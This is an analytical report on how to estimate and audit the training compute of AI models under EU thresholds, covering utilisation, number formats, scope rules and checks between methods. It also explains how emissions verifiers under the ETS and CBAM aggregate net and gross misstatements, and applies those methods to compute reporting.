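The layout of the guidelines supports this reading. One part of the annex covers what a provider should count, including fine-tuning. The margin appears in a separate part, on how to estimate the amount. It is a tolerance for estimation methods, so it doesn't excuse leaving fine-tuning out of the count.

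Suppose a provider reports 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP and its auditor finds that the figure leaves out a fine-tuning run of 0.8 × 10^25. The omission is 20% of the reported figure, so an auditor who treats the 30% as a materiality level would accept the report. But the provider now knows that the total is about 4.8 × 10^25, so 4.0 × 10^25 can't be its best estimate and it should report the corrected total.

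Accepting the lower figure would also apply the 30% margin twice. The corrected estimate of 4.8 × 10^25 is itself uncertain by 30%, so the true total could be about 6.2 × 10^25. That is 56% higher than the figure on file, which everyone involved would describe as accurate to within 30%.

A provider could object that the guidelines require only an overall accuracy of 30%, and that the true figure may well be within 30% of 4.0 × 10^25. Taken literally, this argument works if the provider knows its corrected total to within about 8%, because the top of its range is then at most 5.2 × 10^25. The guidelines don't expressly rule it out, but it would reward precision in a strange way by letting a provider deliberately leave out more compute the better it knew its true total.

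Some omissions are still reasonable. The guidelines allow a standard formula for large language models that leaves out a small part of the calculation because its effect is negligible. A provider that uses the formula has made an approximation and can document it. The fine-tuning run is different because its compute equals a fifth of the reported figure, the guidelines require the provider to count it, and the provider can correct the total with one addition.

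The correction is less obvious when a provider knows that something is missing but not how much. Suppose it bought private synthetic data from a supplier that won't disclose the compute used, and it thinks the amount was between 0.2 and 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, most likely 0.5 × 10^25. If everything else took 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP, its best estimate of the total is 4.5 × 10^25. Under the ETS rule for missing data, it would report 5.0 × 10^25 to avoid an underestimate. The guidelines have no equivalent rule, so the provider can report 4.5 × 10^25, but it can't enter zero for the synthetic data because the amount is uncertain.

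## Where errors in a training compute figure come from

A provider makes an error of scope when it counts the wrong set of operations, for example by leaving out a supplier's synthetic data. The same total can also contain errors of measurement, where the provider doesn't know a quantity exactly, such as the average speed of its chips, and errors of arithmetic, where it has the right quantities but rounds, converts or multiplies them wrongly. Only errors of measurement resemble the uncertainty that the ETS permits. A provider can correct the other two kinds once someone points them out.

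### Counting from chip time

The European Commission's guidelines describe two ways of counting. The hardware-based method multiplies four numbers:

*C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*

*N* is the number of chips, *L* is how many seconds they ran, *H* is one chip's peak theoretical speed in FLOP per second, and *U* is utilisation, the share of that peak speed achieved during training. If the number of chips changes partway through, the provider calculates each period separately and adds the results.

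For the Commission's example of 370,000 hours on H100 chips ("Model H"), with a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second, the calculation is:

1. 370,000 hours × 3,600 = 1.33 × 10^9 chip-seconds.
2. At peak speed, the chips would have performed 1.32 × 10^24 FLOP in that time.
3. At 50% utilisation, they performed 6.59 × 10^23 FLOP.

The Commission gives the result as 6.5 × 10^23, although 6.59 rounds to 6.6. The chip-hours come from the model's published description, but the 50% is the Commission's own assumption. At 40% the total would be 5.3 × 10^23, and at 35% it would be 4.6 × 10^23, 30% less than at 50%.

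The assumption looks high. Erben and colleagues put utilisation in language model training between 20% and 60%. The research group Epoch AI gives 30–50% for large runs in *Estimation*, the method notes for its database of AI models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumed only 15–35% for two Chinese companies, because the companies' H800 chips have the same peak speed as H100s but move data more slowly. If a provider assumes 40% and true utilisation is between 30% and 50%, the true total can be up to a quarter above or below the reported one.

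Model H stays above the 10^23 criterion at all of these values, but Model B, another of the Commission's examples, does not. Training Model B, an image generator, took 200,000 hours on older A100 chips. With a peak speed of 300 trillion FLOP per second and 50% utilisation, its total is 1.08 × 10^23, which the Commission rounds to 10^23. The model would fall under the criterion if utilisation were below about 46%.

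A provider that trained the model itself can work out the utilisation, rather than guess it, by logging how many tokens (words or pieces of words) its chips process per second. *H* × *U* is the speed the chips achieved, so an error in the peak speed cancels out if the provider used the same peak speed to calculate utilisation. The error carries through to the compute figure when the utilisation comes from somewhere else, such as a published average.

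### Number formats, reinforcement learning and restarts

Chips calculate faster with shorter numbers. According to Erben and colleagues, going from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers typically doubles the peak speed. The EU counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, so the provider has to use the peak speed for the format it trained in. Some runs use both formats. If a cluster spends half its time on each at equal utilisation, using the 16-bit speed throughout makes the total a third too low, and using the 8-bit speed makes it a third too high. Where one chip runs both formats at once, Erben and colleagues recommend assuming the shorter one, which tends to overstate the total.

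Specialists don't always use the same peak speed either. For 8-bit training on H800s, Denain and Wu used 1,513 trillion FLOP per second, about 1.5 times their 16-bit figure. Doubling the 16-bit figure instead would give 1,978 trillion and raise the compute total by 31%. Epoch AI describes a worse case, in which the developers of a medical language model reported training for a week on one chip, but not the number format or whether they used the chip's specialised circuits. The two missing details could change the total by a factor of four.

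Reinforcement learning makes average utilisation harder to estimate. In this stage the model generates answers, a program or another model scores them, and the provider adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Chips achieve much lower utilisation when generating text than when training on it. Denain and Wu assume 5–20% for reinforcement learning in their main text but give 1–10% in their appendix. On the logarithmic scale they use, the midpoint of the first range is about three times that of the second, so using the first range instead of the second could triple the estimated compute for that stage.

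The effect of a wrong utilisation rate on the total depends on the stage's share of chip-hours. Suppose pre-training takes 70% of the chip-hours at 40% utilisation and reinforcement learning takes 30% at 10%. The average, weighted by chip-hours, is 31%. A provider that applies 40% throughout overstates its total by 29%, while one that uses the unweighted average of 25% understates its total by 19%.

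Restarts usually matter less. When a chip fails, the provider returns to the last saved copy of the model and repeats the lost steps, so the running time includes idle minutes and repeated work. During the training of Meta's Llama 3, a chip failed about every three hours, but Erben and colleagues cite an estimated loss of 1% of utilisation. They expect a failure about every 30 minutes in a cluster of 100,000 chips. Losing two minutes to each failure would waste almost 7% of the running time.

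Developers also record this time inconsistently. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists about 53,000 chip-hours by training stage. The figure for the long-text stage, which is 9% of the total, covers all the time allocated on the cluster, including startup and recovery from failures. Multiplying those hours by a utilisation measured while the chips were busy would overstate the compute used in that stage.

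### Counting from the model and its data

The architecture-based method ignores the chips and counts the operations that training requires. For a dense transformer, the standard type of language model in which every parameter works on every token, the guidelines give an approximation:

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

*P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. In the forward pass, where the model makes its prediction, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition per token. The backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as much arithmetic, so the total is about six operations per parameter per token.

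Chips can multiply two numbers and add a third in a single step. Epoch AI counts this as two operations, to match the way manufacturers usually state chip speeds, but some sources count it as one. A provider that copies a figure from such a source without converting it reports half the true total.

The Commission's Model G has 2.6 billion parameters and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 1.56 × 10^23 FLOP. The guidelines truncate this to 1.5 × 10^23, which is almost 4% lower. They also truncate Model D's figure from 1.66 to 1.6. Correct rounding to two significant figures can also change a total by several per cent, depending on its first digit. For example, 1.049 × 10^25 rounds to 1.0 × 10^25, a loss of nearly 5%, whereas 9.949 × 10^24 rounds to 9.9 × 10^24, a loss of 0.5%.

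The formula greatly overestimates compute for mixture-of-experts models if the provider enters the total number of parameters. These models divide most of their parameters into groups ("experts") and use only a few groups for each token. Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for any one token, so using the total makes the result more than 30 times too high. The provider has to use active parameters, and can still make a smaller error by miscounting them.

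Some parameters in dense models aren't used in arithmetic either. The model only looks up values in an embedding table, which converts each token into a list of numbers. In Epoch AI's worked example of the original 2017 transformer, the embedding tables hold 29% of the 213 million parameters, so counting the usual two operations per parameter would overstate the forward pass by more than a third. The share is much smaller in today's largest models. The standard formula also overstates compute when some parameters are frozen. If a provider keeps 90% of a model's parameters fixed while it adds the ability to process images, the frozen ones need about four operations per token instead of six, and the formula overstates that stage by 43%.

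Long texts cause an error in the other direction. A transformer compares each token with others in its context (the text it processes at once), and the formula leaves these comparisons out. Erben and colleagues give the example of Llama 3.1 405B. Only about 5% of its training used texts of 131,000 tokens, and most of the rest used texts of about 8,000. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed count.

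The guidelines limit the formula to "large" models to rule out such cases, but their test excludes almost nothing. A model is large if it has significantly more parameters than one-twelfth of the number of tokens in its context. For a context of 131,000 tokens, that is about 11,000 parameters, and even a small language model has many millions. The 2020 paper on scaling laws that the guidelines cite, by Kaplan and colleagues, instead compares one-twelfth of the context with the model's width, the length of the list of numbers representing each token. The Commission seems to have replaced the width with the parameter count by mistake. By that paper's approximation, a model 16,000 numbers wide that trains on texts of 131,000 tokens needs about two-thirds more arithmetic per token than the formula gives.

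### Which operations belong in the total

A perfect count of the wrong operations is still wrong. For the 10^25 test, the European Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. The guidelines then settle some common cases:

| Operations | In the cumulative total? |
|---|---|
| Any training that directly updates the model's parameters | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the provider discards | Yes |
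| Training weights that the provider later merges or uses as a starting point | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Need not count |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) | Need not count |
| Exploratory research, and failed synthetic data experiments whose results the provider discards | Need not count |
| Training the parent model in distillation, where a model learns from another model's output | Need not count |
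| Training auxiliary models, such as a reward model that scores answers | Need not count |
| Recomputing activations to save memory | Need not count |

"Need not" leaves the provider a choice, so two providers could follow the guidelines and still report different totals for the same work.

Generating synthetic data that is later discarded can take a lot of compute. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it has to count the compute used to generate all 100. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes six. When a model generates data for another of the same size and the provider keeps one token in ten, each token kept takes 20 operations per parameter to produce, over three times as many as training on it once. But if the experiment fails and the provider discards all 100 samples, it doesn't have to count any of that compute.

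The distillation exemption covers the compute used to train the parent model, but not the compute used to generate private training data with it for the smaller model. If the parent has ten times as many parameters as the smaller model, generating one token takes 20 operations per parameter of the smaller model, even if the provider keeps every token.

The guidelines exempt the training of reward models but don't specify whether running them counts. The general rule suggests it does, since the scores shape what the model learns. How much compute this adds depends on how the provider scores the answers. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), which describes two Cantonese models, reports that scoring took 0.003 hours over the 150 training steps of the first reinforcement learning stage. A reward model as large as the model in training would add about a quarter to the compute used to generate each answer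 and train on it.

Activations are the intermediate results of the forward pass. The backward pass needs them, but storing them all takes a lot of memory, so many developers delete some and recompute them when needed. Recomputing all of them adds a second forward pass, which raises the work from six operations per parameter per token to eight. A provider that takes its total from a counter on the chip could therefore overstate it by up to a third compared with one that uses the six-operation formula.

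Merging models can lead to double counting. Suppose a provider spends 5 × 10^24 FLOP on a base model, trains two variants of it with 0.5 × 10^24 each, and averages their parameters. Erben and colleagues recommend counting the shared base once, which gives 6 × 10^24. Adding up the total compute behind each variant counts the base twice and gives 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the EU threshold.

### How much compute goes into later stages

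A few years ago, a provider could leave out everything after pre-training and still report a nearly correct compute figure. Erben and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, took only about 1% as much compute as pre-training for Llama 3 405B. For DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in 2025, they estimate that post-training took about 20% of the compute.

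Some 2026 figures are much higher. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, says that 85% of the compute for its Composer 2.5 model went into additional training and reinforcement learning on top of Kimi K2.5. The EU total includes the training of any weights the provider starts from, so the remaining 15% counts even though another company did that training. A provider would understate its total by 15% if it counted only its own training, and by 85% if it reported only the base model's compute.

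Reinforcement learning in *CantoneseLLM v2* took 1,697 chip-hours, or 84% of the training total, against 327 for all other stages. Its share of the operations was probably smaller, because generating answers took more than 80% of the time per step in the main stage for both models. If the chips ran at a quarter of the utilisation of the other stages, reinforcement learning would account for about 56% of the operations. In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, the released reinforcement learning run took 763 chip-hours, or 1.4% of the total. These projects are too small to establish a typical share for models near 10^25 FLOP, but the difference between them suggests that assuming one is risky.

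The standard formula also misses some of the compute used in this stage. If a provider counts each reinforcement learning token at six operations per parameter, it leaves out the two needed to generate the token, which are a quarter of the total. The missing share can be far larger when the system explores many possibilities before choosing one. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that learned by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move and about 10^11 to train on it, according to Erben and colleagues. Counting only the training would have captured less than 0.2% of the total.

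The compute used to generate synthetic data is harder to estimate. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. They don't break down the rest, which went to experiments, synthetic data and other research. If a tenth of it went to private synthetic data for the released models, that data cost nearly as much as the final runs.

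By the same estimates, final runs took 12.3% of research and development compute spending at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at its competitor MiniMax. A provider that counted all its research and development compute, instead of only the final run, could therefore report something like four to ten times the correct figure. The true factor is probably lower, because these are shares of spending and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs.

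Failed runs cause the same problem on a smaller scale. In *CantoneseLLM v2*, failed attempts added 775 chip-hours, or 46%, to the reinforcement learning stage. They contributed nothing to the finished models except perhaps lessons for the developers, so they probably need not count, but any bill for the chips would include them. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* leaves discarded runs and retries out of its chip-hours, along with the time spent running models to translate text. If the developers trained on those translations and kept them private, the translation time would belong in an EU total.

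### Checking one method against the other

Erben and colleagues recommend that providers report both a hardware-based and an architecture-based estimate. Chip time covers everything that ran on the hardware, so they treat the hardware-based figure as an upper bound. An architecture-based figure far below it could mean that the provider left out a stage.

The comparison is too coarse to catch small errors. The gap averages a factor of about 1.4 in published cases, and Erben and colleagues cite earlier work that found differences of up to a factor of two. They would treat a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance. For anything smaller, an authority would have to ask for the inputs and work out the reason. Estimates based on a provider's own records should agree more closely than those based on published data, since the provider doesn't have to guess its utilisation.

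To get a single figure, the study's main text recommends the geometric mean of the two estimates (the square root of their product), but its annex recommends the harmonic mean, which is always lower when the estimates differ. For estimates of 8.5 × 10^24 and 1.19 × 10^25, the geometric mean is 1.006 × 10^25 and the harmonic mean is 9.92 × 10^24. The inconsistency may be an oversight, but in this case it would decide which side of the EU threshold the model is on.

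Close agreement can also be misleading. To measure utilisation, a provider usually multiplies the tokens processed per second by 6 × *P* and divides by the combined peak speed of its chips. The hardware-based method then multiplies utilisation by the peak speed and the running time, which cancels the division and gives 6 × *P* × *D* again. If the model has 20 billion active parameters and the provider wrongly counts 18 billion, both estimates match but are 10% too low.

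An auditor therefore needs at least one figure that doesn't come from the same calculation. Rental invoices or electricity records can confirm the chip-hours, and Erben and colleagues suggest using energy consumption for a separate estimate. Epoch AI's power formula, which includes the rest of the server and cooling, implies that Model H's 370,000 chip-hours would have used about 510 megawatt-hours. An electricity bill for twice that amount would suggest missing chip-hours. But the formula assumes that the chips draw their full rated power, so it gives little indication of whether utilisation was 35% or 50%.

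The best check depends on the error. The sizes below come from the cases above, and most would be different for another model.

| Error | Kind | Example of size | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing 40% utilisation | Measurement | Up to 25% either way | Logs of tokens processed per second |
| Ignoring comparisons in long texts | Measurement | 6% too low | A detailed count for each layer of the model |
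| Not knowing the number format | Measurement | Up to a factor of 4 | The training code |
| Rounding down | Arithmetic | 4% too low | Repeating the calculation |
| Counting a multiplication and addition as one operation | Arithmetic | 50% too low | Comparing the two methods |
| Using all the parameters of a mixture-of-experts model | Arithmetic | Over 30 times too high | Comparing the two methods |
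| Leaving out training after the base model | Scope | 20% to 85% too low | Invoices and a list of every training stage |
| Including failed attempts | Scope | 46% too high for one stage | Records of which run produced the released model |

### What outsiders can estimate

Erben and colleagues expect major developers to track their compute carefully because it is so expensive. They still regard every total as approximate, since software and chip design affect how many operations the hardware performs. The Commission's 30% margin for providers is much tighter than an outsider can usually achieve.

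Epoch AI labels each estimate "confident", "likely" or "speculative", with 90% ranges that extend to within a factor of 3, 10 and about 31 respectively. Its estimate for GPT-4 is speculative because it relies on second-hand reports of the hardware and training time. When a developer publishes enough detail, Epoch AI prefers to count operations from the architecture, since the hardware-based method usually requires a guess at utilisation. For OpenAI's 2020 image model iGPT-L, Epoch AI had only a statement that training took roughly 2,500 chip-days, so it assumed 16-bit numbers and 30% utilisation to get 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

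If a developer publishes almost nothing, Epoch AI can estimate a model's training compute by comparing its test scores with those of models whose compute is known. This only works well for models trained with similarly efficient methods, because a more efficient method gets the same score from less compute.

The confidence levels are broad categories, and the "confident" one also includes figures that developers report directly, so its factor-of-three range doesn't show that developers' own figures are that far off. But the range limits what an outside estimate can prove. If Epoch AI rated an estimate of 9 × 10^24 FLOP as "confident", the 90% range would run from 3 × 10^24 to 2.7 × 10^25. An authority could use that estimate as a reason to ask for the provider's records, but not to decide whether the model had passed 10^25 FLOP.

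## Adding up misstatements

An auditor who can see a provider's records may find several errors in one report, some making the total too high and others too low. Emissions verifiers have the same problem with fuels and meters. They can add the errors with their signs, so that overstatements cancel understatements (net aggregation), or ignore the signs and add the sizes (gross aggregation). The results can differ widely. In both main examples below, the net error is under 5% and the gross error is over 7%.

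### The net calculation

The verification regulation, in the consolidated text on EUR-Lex (2025), tests misstatements "individually or when aggregated with other misstatements" but doesn't specify whether to keep the signs. The European Commission keeps them in its guidance for verifiers:

1. For each item, such as a fuel, subtract the verifier's value from the reported value. A negative difference means the operator reported too little.
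2. Add up the differences with their signs.
3. Divide by the total reported emissions and compare the percentage with the materiality level.

Suppose an installation reports 400,000 tonnes from three source streams (the fuels or materials that cause its emissions), and the verifier disagrees with all three figures.

| Stream | Reported (tonnes) | Verifier's value | Difference | Share of reported total |
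|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | 250,000 | 262,000 | −12,000 | 3.0% |
| Coal | 100,000 | 91,000 | +9,000 | 2.25% |
| Waste | 50,000 | 58,000 | −8,000 | 2.0% |
| Total | 400,000 | 411,000 | −11,000 | 2.75% |

The net error is an understatement of 11,000 tonnes, or 2.75%. The gross error is 29,000 tonnes, or 7.25%. A site of this size usually has a 5% materiality level, so the report passes on the net figure. It would fail if the site's past emissions put it in category C, where the level is 2%.

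The operator still has to correct the errors. If it doesn't, the verifier lists them, and the competent authority can replace the reported total with its own conservative estimate even though the report passed verification. At €80 per allowance, the 11,000 tonnes are worth €880,000.

In its 2012 guidance for installations, the European Commission warned that offsetting is "not a mandate for leniency". The verifier still has to assess each item's error against the materiality threshold, because an error that is small for the whole site can point to a problem in one stream. The error in the waste figure is only 2% of the site's total but 16% of the waste stream, which could mean a faulty weighbridge or a missing supplier.

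The February 2026 edition of the European Commission's aviation guidance keeps the warning, though the phrase is now "excuse for leniency". The Commission presents the net calculation as "one way" to test materiality when the verifier knows the actual value.

Correcting one error can make a report fail if that error partly offset others. If the operator in the example corrects only the coal figure, its reported total falls to 391,000 tonnes. The two remaining errors are both understatements and add up to 20,000 tonnes, or 5.1% of that total, so the report fails.

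The net method also fits awkwardly with the word "individually" in the regulation. Suppose the gas figure were 25,000 tonnes too low and the coal figure 24,000 too high. Each error is above the site's 20,000-tonne limit, so on a literal reading each is a material misstatement, even though the net error is only 1,000 tonnes. The Commission acknowledges in its guidance that the error in one stream can be above the threshold while the net error is below it, but unlike the regulation, the guidance isn't binding. A cautious verifier would not pass this report until the operator had corrected both figures.

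Verifiers cannot always tell whether an error is an overstatement or an understatement. If a badly installed meter is less accurate than the rules permit, the verifier may know the size of the excess uncertainty but not whether the meter read high or low. Adding this error to a known understatement is safer than assuming the two cancel, because the check is mainly meant to stop operators surrendering too few allowances.

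### What the gross figure adds

The European Commission's *Guidance on CBAM verification and accreditation for verifiers and national accreditation bodies* (2026) says that a verifier who finds errors in both directions should calculate the gross error as well as the net error, because a report full of mistakes can look accurate if they cancel out. This advice covers imported goods, not the EU ETS, but both schemes calculate net error in the same way.

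The CBAM text tells verifiers to divide the gross error by the "total sum of reported errors". The intended divisor was probably the reported total, because dividing the gross error by the sum of the same absolute errors would always give 100%, however accurate the report was.

The European Commission treats the gross error as a better guide to the size of the mistakes, but it doesn't state that a report fails if its gross error exceeds 5%. A good reason not to go further is that the gross error depends on how the verifier divides up the report. If the verifier in the example combined gas and coal into one item, their errors would partly cancel and leave 3,000 tonnes. Adding the 8,000 tonnes for waste would give a gross error of 11,000 tonnes, the same as the net error. An operator facing a limit on gross error would therefore want as few items as possible.

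An ETS monitoring plan fixes the list of source streams in advance, but there is no equivalent for training compute. Suppose a provider records 10% too few chip-hours for a training stage and overestimates utilisation by 10%. Its compute figure is 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99 of the true amount, an error of 1%. The gross error is also 1% if the auditor treats the stage as one item, but about 20% if they count the two inputs separately.

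The Commission tells CBAM verifiers to convert errors in fuel quantities and emission factors into emissions before adding them. Even then, errors in two numbers that the operator multiplies together don't add up exactly. Suppose an operator reports 100,000 tonnes of coal at 2.4 tonnes of CO2 per tonne, and the correct figures are 105,000 and 2.3. Calculated separately, the quantity error is an understatement of 12,000 tonnes of CO2 and the factor error an overstatement of 10,000, leaving a net understatement of 2,000. Recalculating with both correct figures gives 241,500 tonnes instead of 240,000, so the real understatement is 1,500. The verifier should therefore recalculate the whole stream with both corrections applied together.

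### Extending an error found in a sample

The calculations so far assume that the verifier has a value for every item. In practice it may have checked only some of the records behind each value, so it has to decide what the errors in those records imply for the rest.

In its 2012 guidance on sampling under Article 20 of the verification regulation, the European Commission expects the verifier to ask the operator for the root cause of any error and to estimate the total likely misstatement in all the data. The verifier then reassesses the risk of errors elsewhere and usually enlarges the sample.

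Suppose 1,000 coal deliveries account for 100,000 tonnes of CO2. The verifier picks 60 at random, which account for 6,000 tonnes, and finds three entries that are too low by a total of 90 tonnes. That is 1.5% of the sample's emissions, so a simple projection puts the understatement across all 1,000 deliveries at 1,500 tonnes. Correcting the three entries removes 90 tonnes of that understatement and leaves an estimated 1,410 tonnes undetected.

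Whether the projection is sensible depends on the cause:

- If staff mistyped three unrelated delivery notes, the other 940 deliveries probably contain similar slips. The 1,500 tonnes is then a reasonable estimate, although a rough one because it rests on three errors.
- If a temporary worker made all three mistakes in one weekend, the verifier can check every entry from that weekend and may be able to confine the error to it.
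- If a spreadsheet formula left out part of every load from one haulier, the operator can recalculate all of that haulier's deliveries and replace the estimate with an exact correction.

The European Commission allows verifiers to project results onto the unchecked data only if they used statistical sampling, which selects records randomly or by a similarly objective method. A verifier who picked the 60 largest or most suspicious of 1,000 deliveries can't assume that the other 940 have the same error rate. Picking records haphazardly doesn't solve this, because people tend to choose those that are easy to find.

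This leaves a gap in the guidance, because the Commission considers non-statistical sampling appropriate for most verifications but also wants verifiers to estimate the total misstatement from the errors they find. A verifier who finds errors in a hand-picked sample has to trace their cause and then test more records, possibly all of them. The Commission suggests that when there are only a dozen invoices, checking every one may be simpler.

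An error also changes how much checking the verifier needs to do elsewhere. The Commission expresses this as a formula:

verification risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Verification risk is the chance of giving the wrong opinion, and detection risk is the chance that the verifier's own checks miss a material error. If the verifier wants a verification risk of 5%, assumes an inherent risk of 100% and trusts the operator's controls enough to put control risk at 10%, it can accept a detection risk of 50%. If the errors then lead it to raise its estimate of control risk to 50%, the acceptable detection risk falls to 10%. Under the simplified sampling used earlier for the 5% level, that takes 45 checks instead of 14. The Commission intends the formula mainly as an illustration, since nobody can measure these risks precisely.

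### How other auditors treat offsetting

CORSIA appears to let over- and understatements balance out in an airline's report, much as the EU does. California uses a one-sided test for offset projects, which earn credits by reducing emissions. A project report is materially misstated if it overstates the reductions by more than 5%, but an understatement of any size, which only reduces the credits the developer earns, is not material.

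Financial auditors are more wary of offsetting. Under International Standard on Auditing 450, a misstatement that is material on its own is unlikely to be offset by others. For example, a company that overstates both its revenue and its costs by €10 million reports the right profit, but its accounts still mislead anyone who relies on the revenue figure. Offsetting within a single account balance may be acceptable, provided the auditor first considers whether there are further undetected errors. Under the standard, auditors count errors projected from a sample as well as those they have identified.

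The difference in strictness mostly reflects how people use the figures. Investors read revenue and costs separately, but an ETS operator surrenders allowances for its total emissions, and a tonne from gas costs the same as a tonne from coal. Compute thresholds also apply to a total.

### A training run with errors in three stages

Suppose a provider reports 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP for a model, and an auditor recalculates the compute for each stage. Amounts in the table are in units of 10^24 FLOP.

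| Stage | Reported | Auditor's value | Difference | Error as a share of the stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 8.5 | 8.3 | +0.2 | 2.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.8 | 0.95 | −0.15 | 19% |
| Synthetic data | 0.4 | 0.8 | −0.4 | 100% |
| Total | 9.7 | 10.05 | −0.35 | 3.6% |

The net error is 3.6% and the gross error is 0.75 × 10^24, or 7.7%. Under the ETS method with a 5% materiality level, the report would pass the percentage test, even though the corrected total is above 10^25.

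The stage figures are much less reassuring than the total. The provider counted only half of the compute behind its synthetic data, but pre-training is so large that a 2.4% error there cancels half of that omission. Under a law that didn't count synthetic data, the provider would report 9.3 against the auditor's 9.25, an overstatement of about 0.5%. The same records would therefore produce very different net errors under the two laws.

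Whether the pre-training error should offset the others depends on what caused it. Suppose the provider used a counter on the chips that included 0.2 × 10^24 FLOP of recomputed activations, and it can document that amount. The European Commission's guidelines let providers leave these out, so offsetting is fair because the provider could have reported 8.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The higher figure wasn't strictly a misstatement, since the exclusion is optional. The auditor should ask the provider to restate the whole total on a consistent basis, so that it doesn't apply the permitted exclusions only where they benefit it.

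Now suppose instead that the auditor only estimated a slightly lower utilisation for pre-training. Perhaps neither side knows utilisation to within 2.4%. An ETS verifier wouldn't count an error within permitted uncertainty as a misstatement, and it would be inconsistent to exclude such errors when they hurt the operator but include them when they help. If the auditor leaves the provider's pre-training figure alone, both remaining errors are understatements. They add up to 0.55 × 10^24, or 5.7%, which brings the total to 10.25 × 10^24, and the report fails at the 5% threshold.

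Without an equivalent rule for compute, it is probably best to require equally good evidence for upward and downward corrections. Once an auditor has found an omission, a provider just below a threshold has a strong incentive to search its records for overstatements and much less reason to look for further omissions. The overstatements it finds may be real, but omissions will not have received the same scrutiny.

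Two of the three errors are understatements, which by itself is weak evidence of deliberate understatement. If honest errors were equally likely in each direction, at least two out of three would be understatements half the time.

### Errors with a common cause

Two lines in an auditor's table can result from the same mistake. In the example, the provider's software might have labelled 0.15 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning as pre-training. Moving that compute to the right stage fully corrects the reinforcement learning figure and reduces the pre-training overstatement to 0.05 × 10^24 FLOP. The net error stays at 3.6%, but the gross error falls from 7.7% to 4.6%.

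Offsetting is clearly fair here because the mislabelling moved compute between stages without changing the total. Gross aggregation would count that one error twice. An auditor should therefore identify what caused the misstatements before adding them up, or a single labelling mistake could look like evidence of poor controls throughout the company.

A common cause can also bias several stages in the same direction, as the badly adjusted weighbridge did with the truckloads of coal. Suppose a training run has three stages of equal size, and the provider calculates the compute for all three with one script that undercounts active parameters by 10%. The total is then 10% too low, whereas independent errors of 10% in each stage would give an uncertainty of about 6% in the total.

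An auditor who finds that mistake in one stage must correct it wherever the provider used the script. Recording the error only for the sampled stage would miss two-thirds of it. The auditor doesn't need random sampling to justify extending the correction, because they know how the error arose and can rerun the calculation.

If the provider mistyped the number of chips for one week of reinforcement learning, the auditor has no reason to increase its pre-training figure by the same percentage. The auditor should check other manual entries, which carry a similar risk, and treat automatically recorded figures separately. Similarly, when an operator's controls vary in quality, ETS verifiers can take a larger sample where they have less confidence. If they don't, under the European Commission's sampling guidance they should apply their lowest level of confidence to all the controls and test each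 one.

### Pooling runs and model versions

ETS operators can't offset an error at one installation against an error at another. Each installation has its own report and materiality level, and the European Commission doesn't allow verifiers to combine data from several installations when they sample.

The same should apply to separate AI models. Suppose a provider reports 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP for one model and 8.0 × 10^24 for another, when the true figures are 10.2 × 10^24 and 7.4 × 10^24. The combined total of 17.6 × 10^24 is correct, but no compute threshold applies to it. The errors are 6.3% and 7.5% of the reported figures, so both would fail at 5%.

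Overstating the compute of one training run can properly offset understating another's if both runs contributed to the same model, because the EU and New York rules add their compute together. This applies, for example, when a provider pre-trains a model in two runs, starting the second from the weights of the first. The auditor still has to check that each run contributed to the model. Otherwise a provider could hide an omission by adding a discarded run and claiming the excess as an offset.

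Misstatements are harder to add up across model versions because versions often share a base model. Suppose a provider reports 5.0 × 10^24 FLOP for a base model and the true figure is 5.4 × 10^24. It then makes a lightly tuned version with a reported total of 5.5 × 10^24 and a reasoning version with a reported total of 12.0 × 10^24. Both totals are too low by 0.4 × 10^24, which is 7.3% of the first but only 3.3% of the second. At a 5% threshold, the error would be material for the tuned version but not for the reasoning version. Pooling the two would give 4.6% and count the base model twice.

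The European Commission's guidelines treat a provider's later development from the same large pre-training run as part of the same model. But when versions branch from that run, training one adds nothing to the capabilities of another, so it makes more sense to calculate a total for each branch than to pool them. Each total would include the shared base once, and an error in the base would be corrected in every total.

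Auditors can share some of the work between models without pooling the errors. Under the Commission's sampling guidance, one test of each type of automated control may be enough if the operator's general IT controls are effective. Similarly, an auditor could test a provider's compute-logging software once and rely on the result for every run that used the same version and settings. The auditor would still need to check that each model's list of runs was complete.

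## When an error below the percentage level is still material

Under Article 22 of the verification regulation, operators must correct every misstatement the verifier reports to them, so the 5% and 2% levels apply only to errors that remain at the end of verification. In its August 2026 guidance for CBAM verifiers, the European Commission stresses that materiality "is not a tolerance band".

### Errors that stay in the report

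Some errors stay in the emissions report because nobody can correct them. The European Commission gives the example of a plant that burns 3,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year. Its monitoring plan allows an uncertainty of 6%, but the verifier finds the actual figure is 8%. The excess of 2%, or 60 tonnes of oil, counts as a misstatement. If the operator has better data from another source, it must use them. If it doesn't, the verifier can still approve the report, because 2% is below the 5% level it chose for fuel consumption. The verifier must mention the error in its own report, and the operator should fix or replace the instrument to prevent the same error next year.

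Other errors remain because the operator refuses to correct them or doesn't do so in time. The verifier then has to ask what caused them and decide whether their effect is material.

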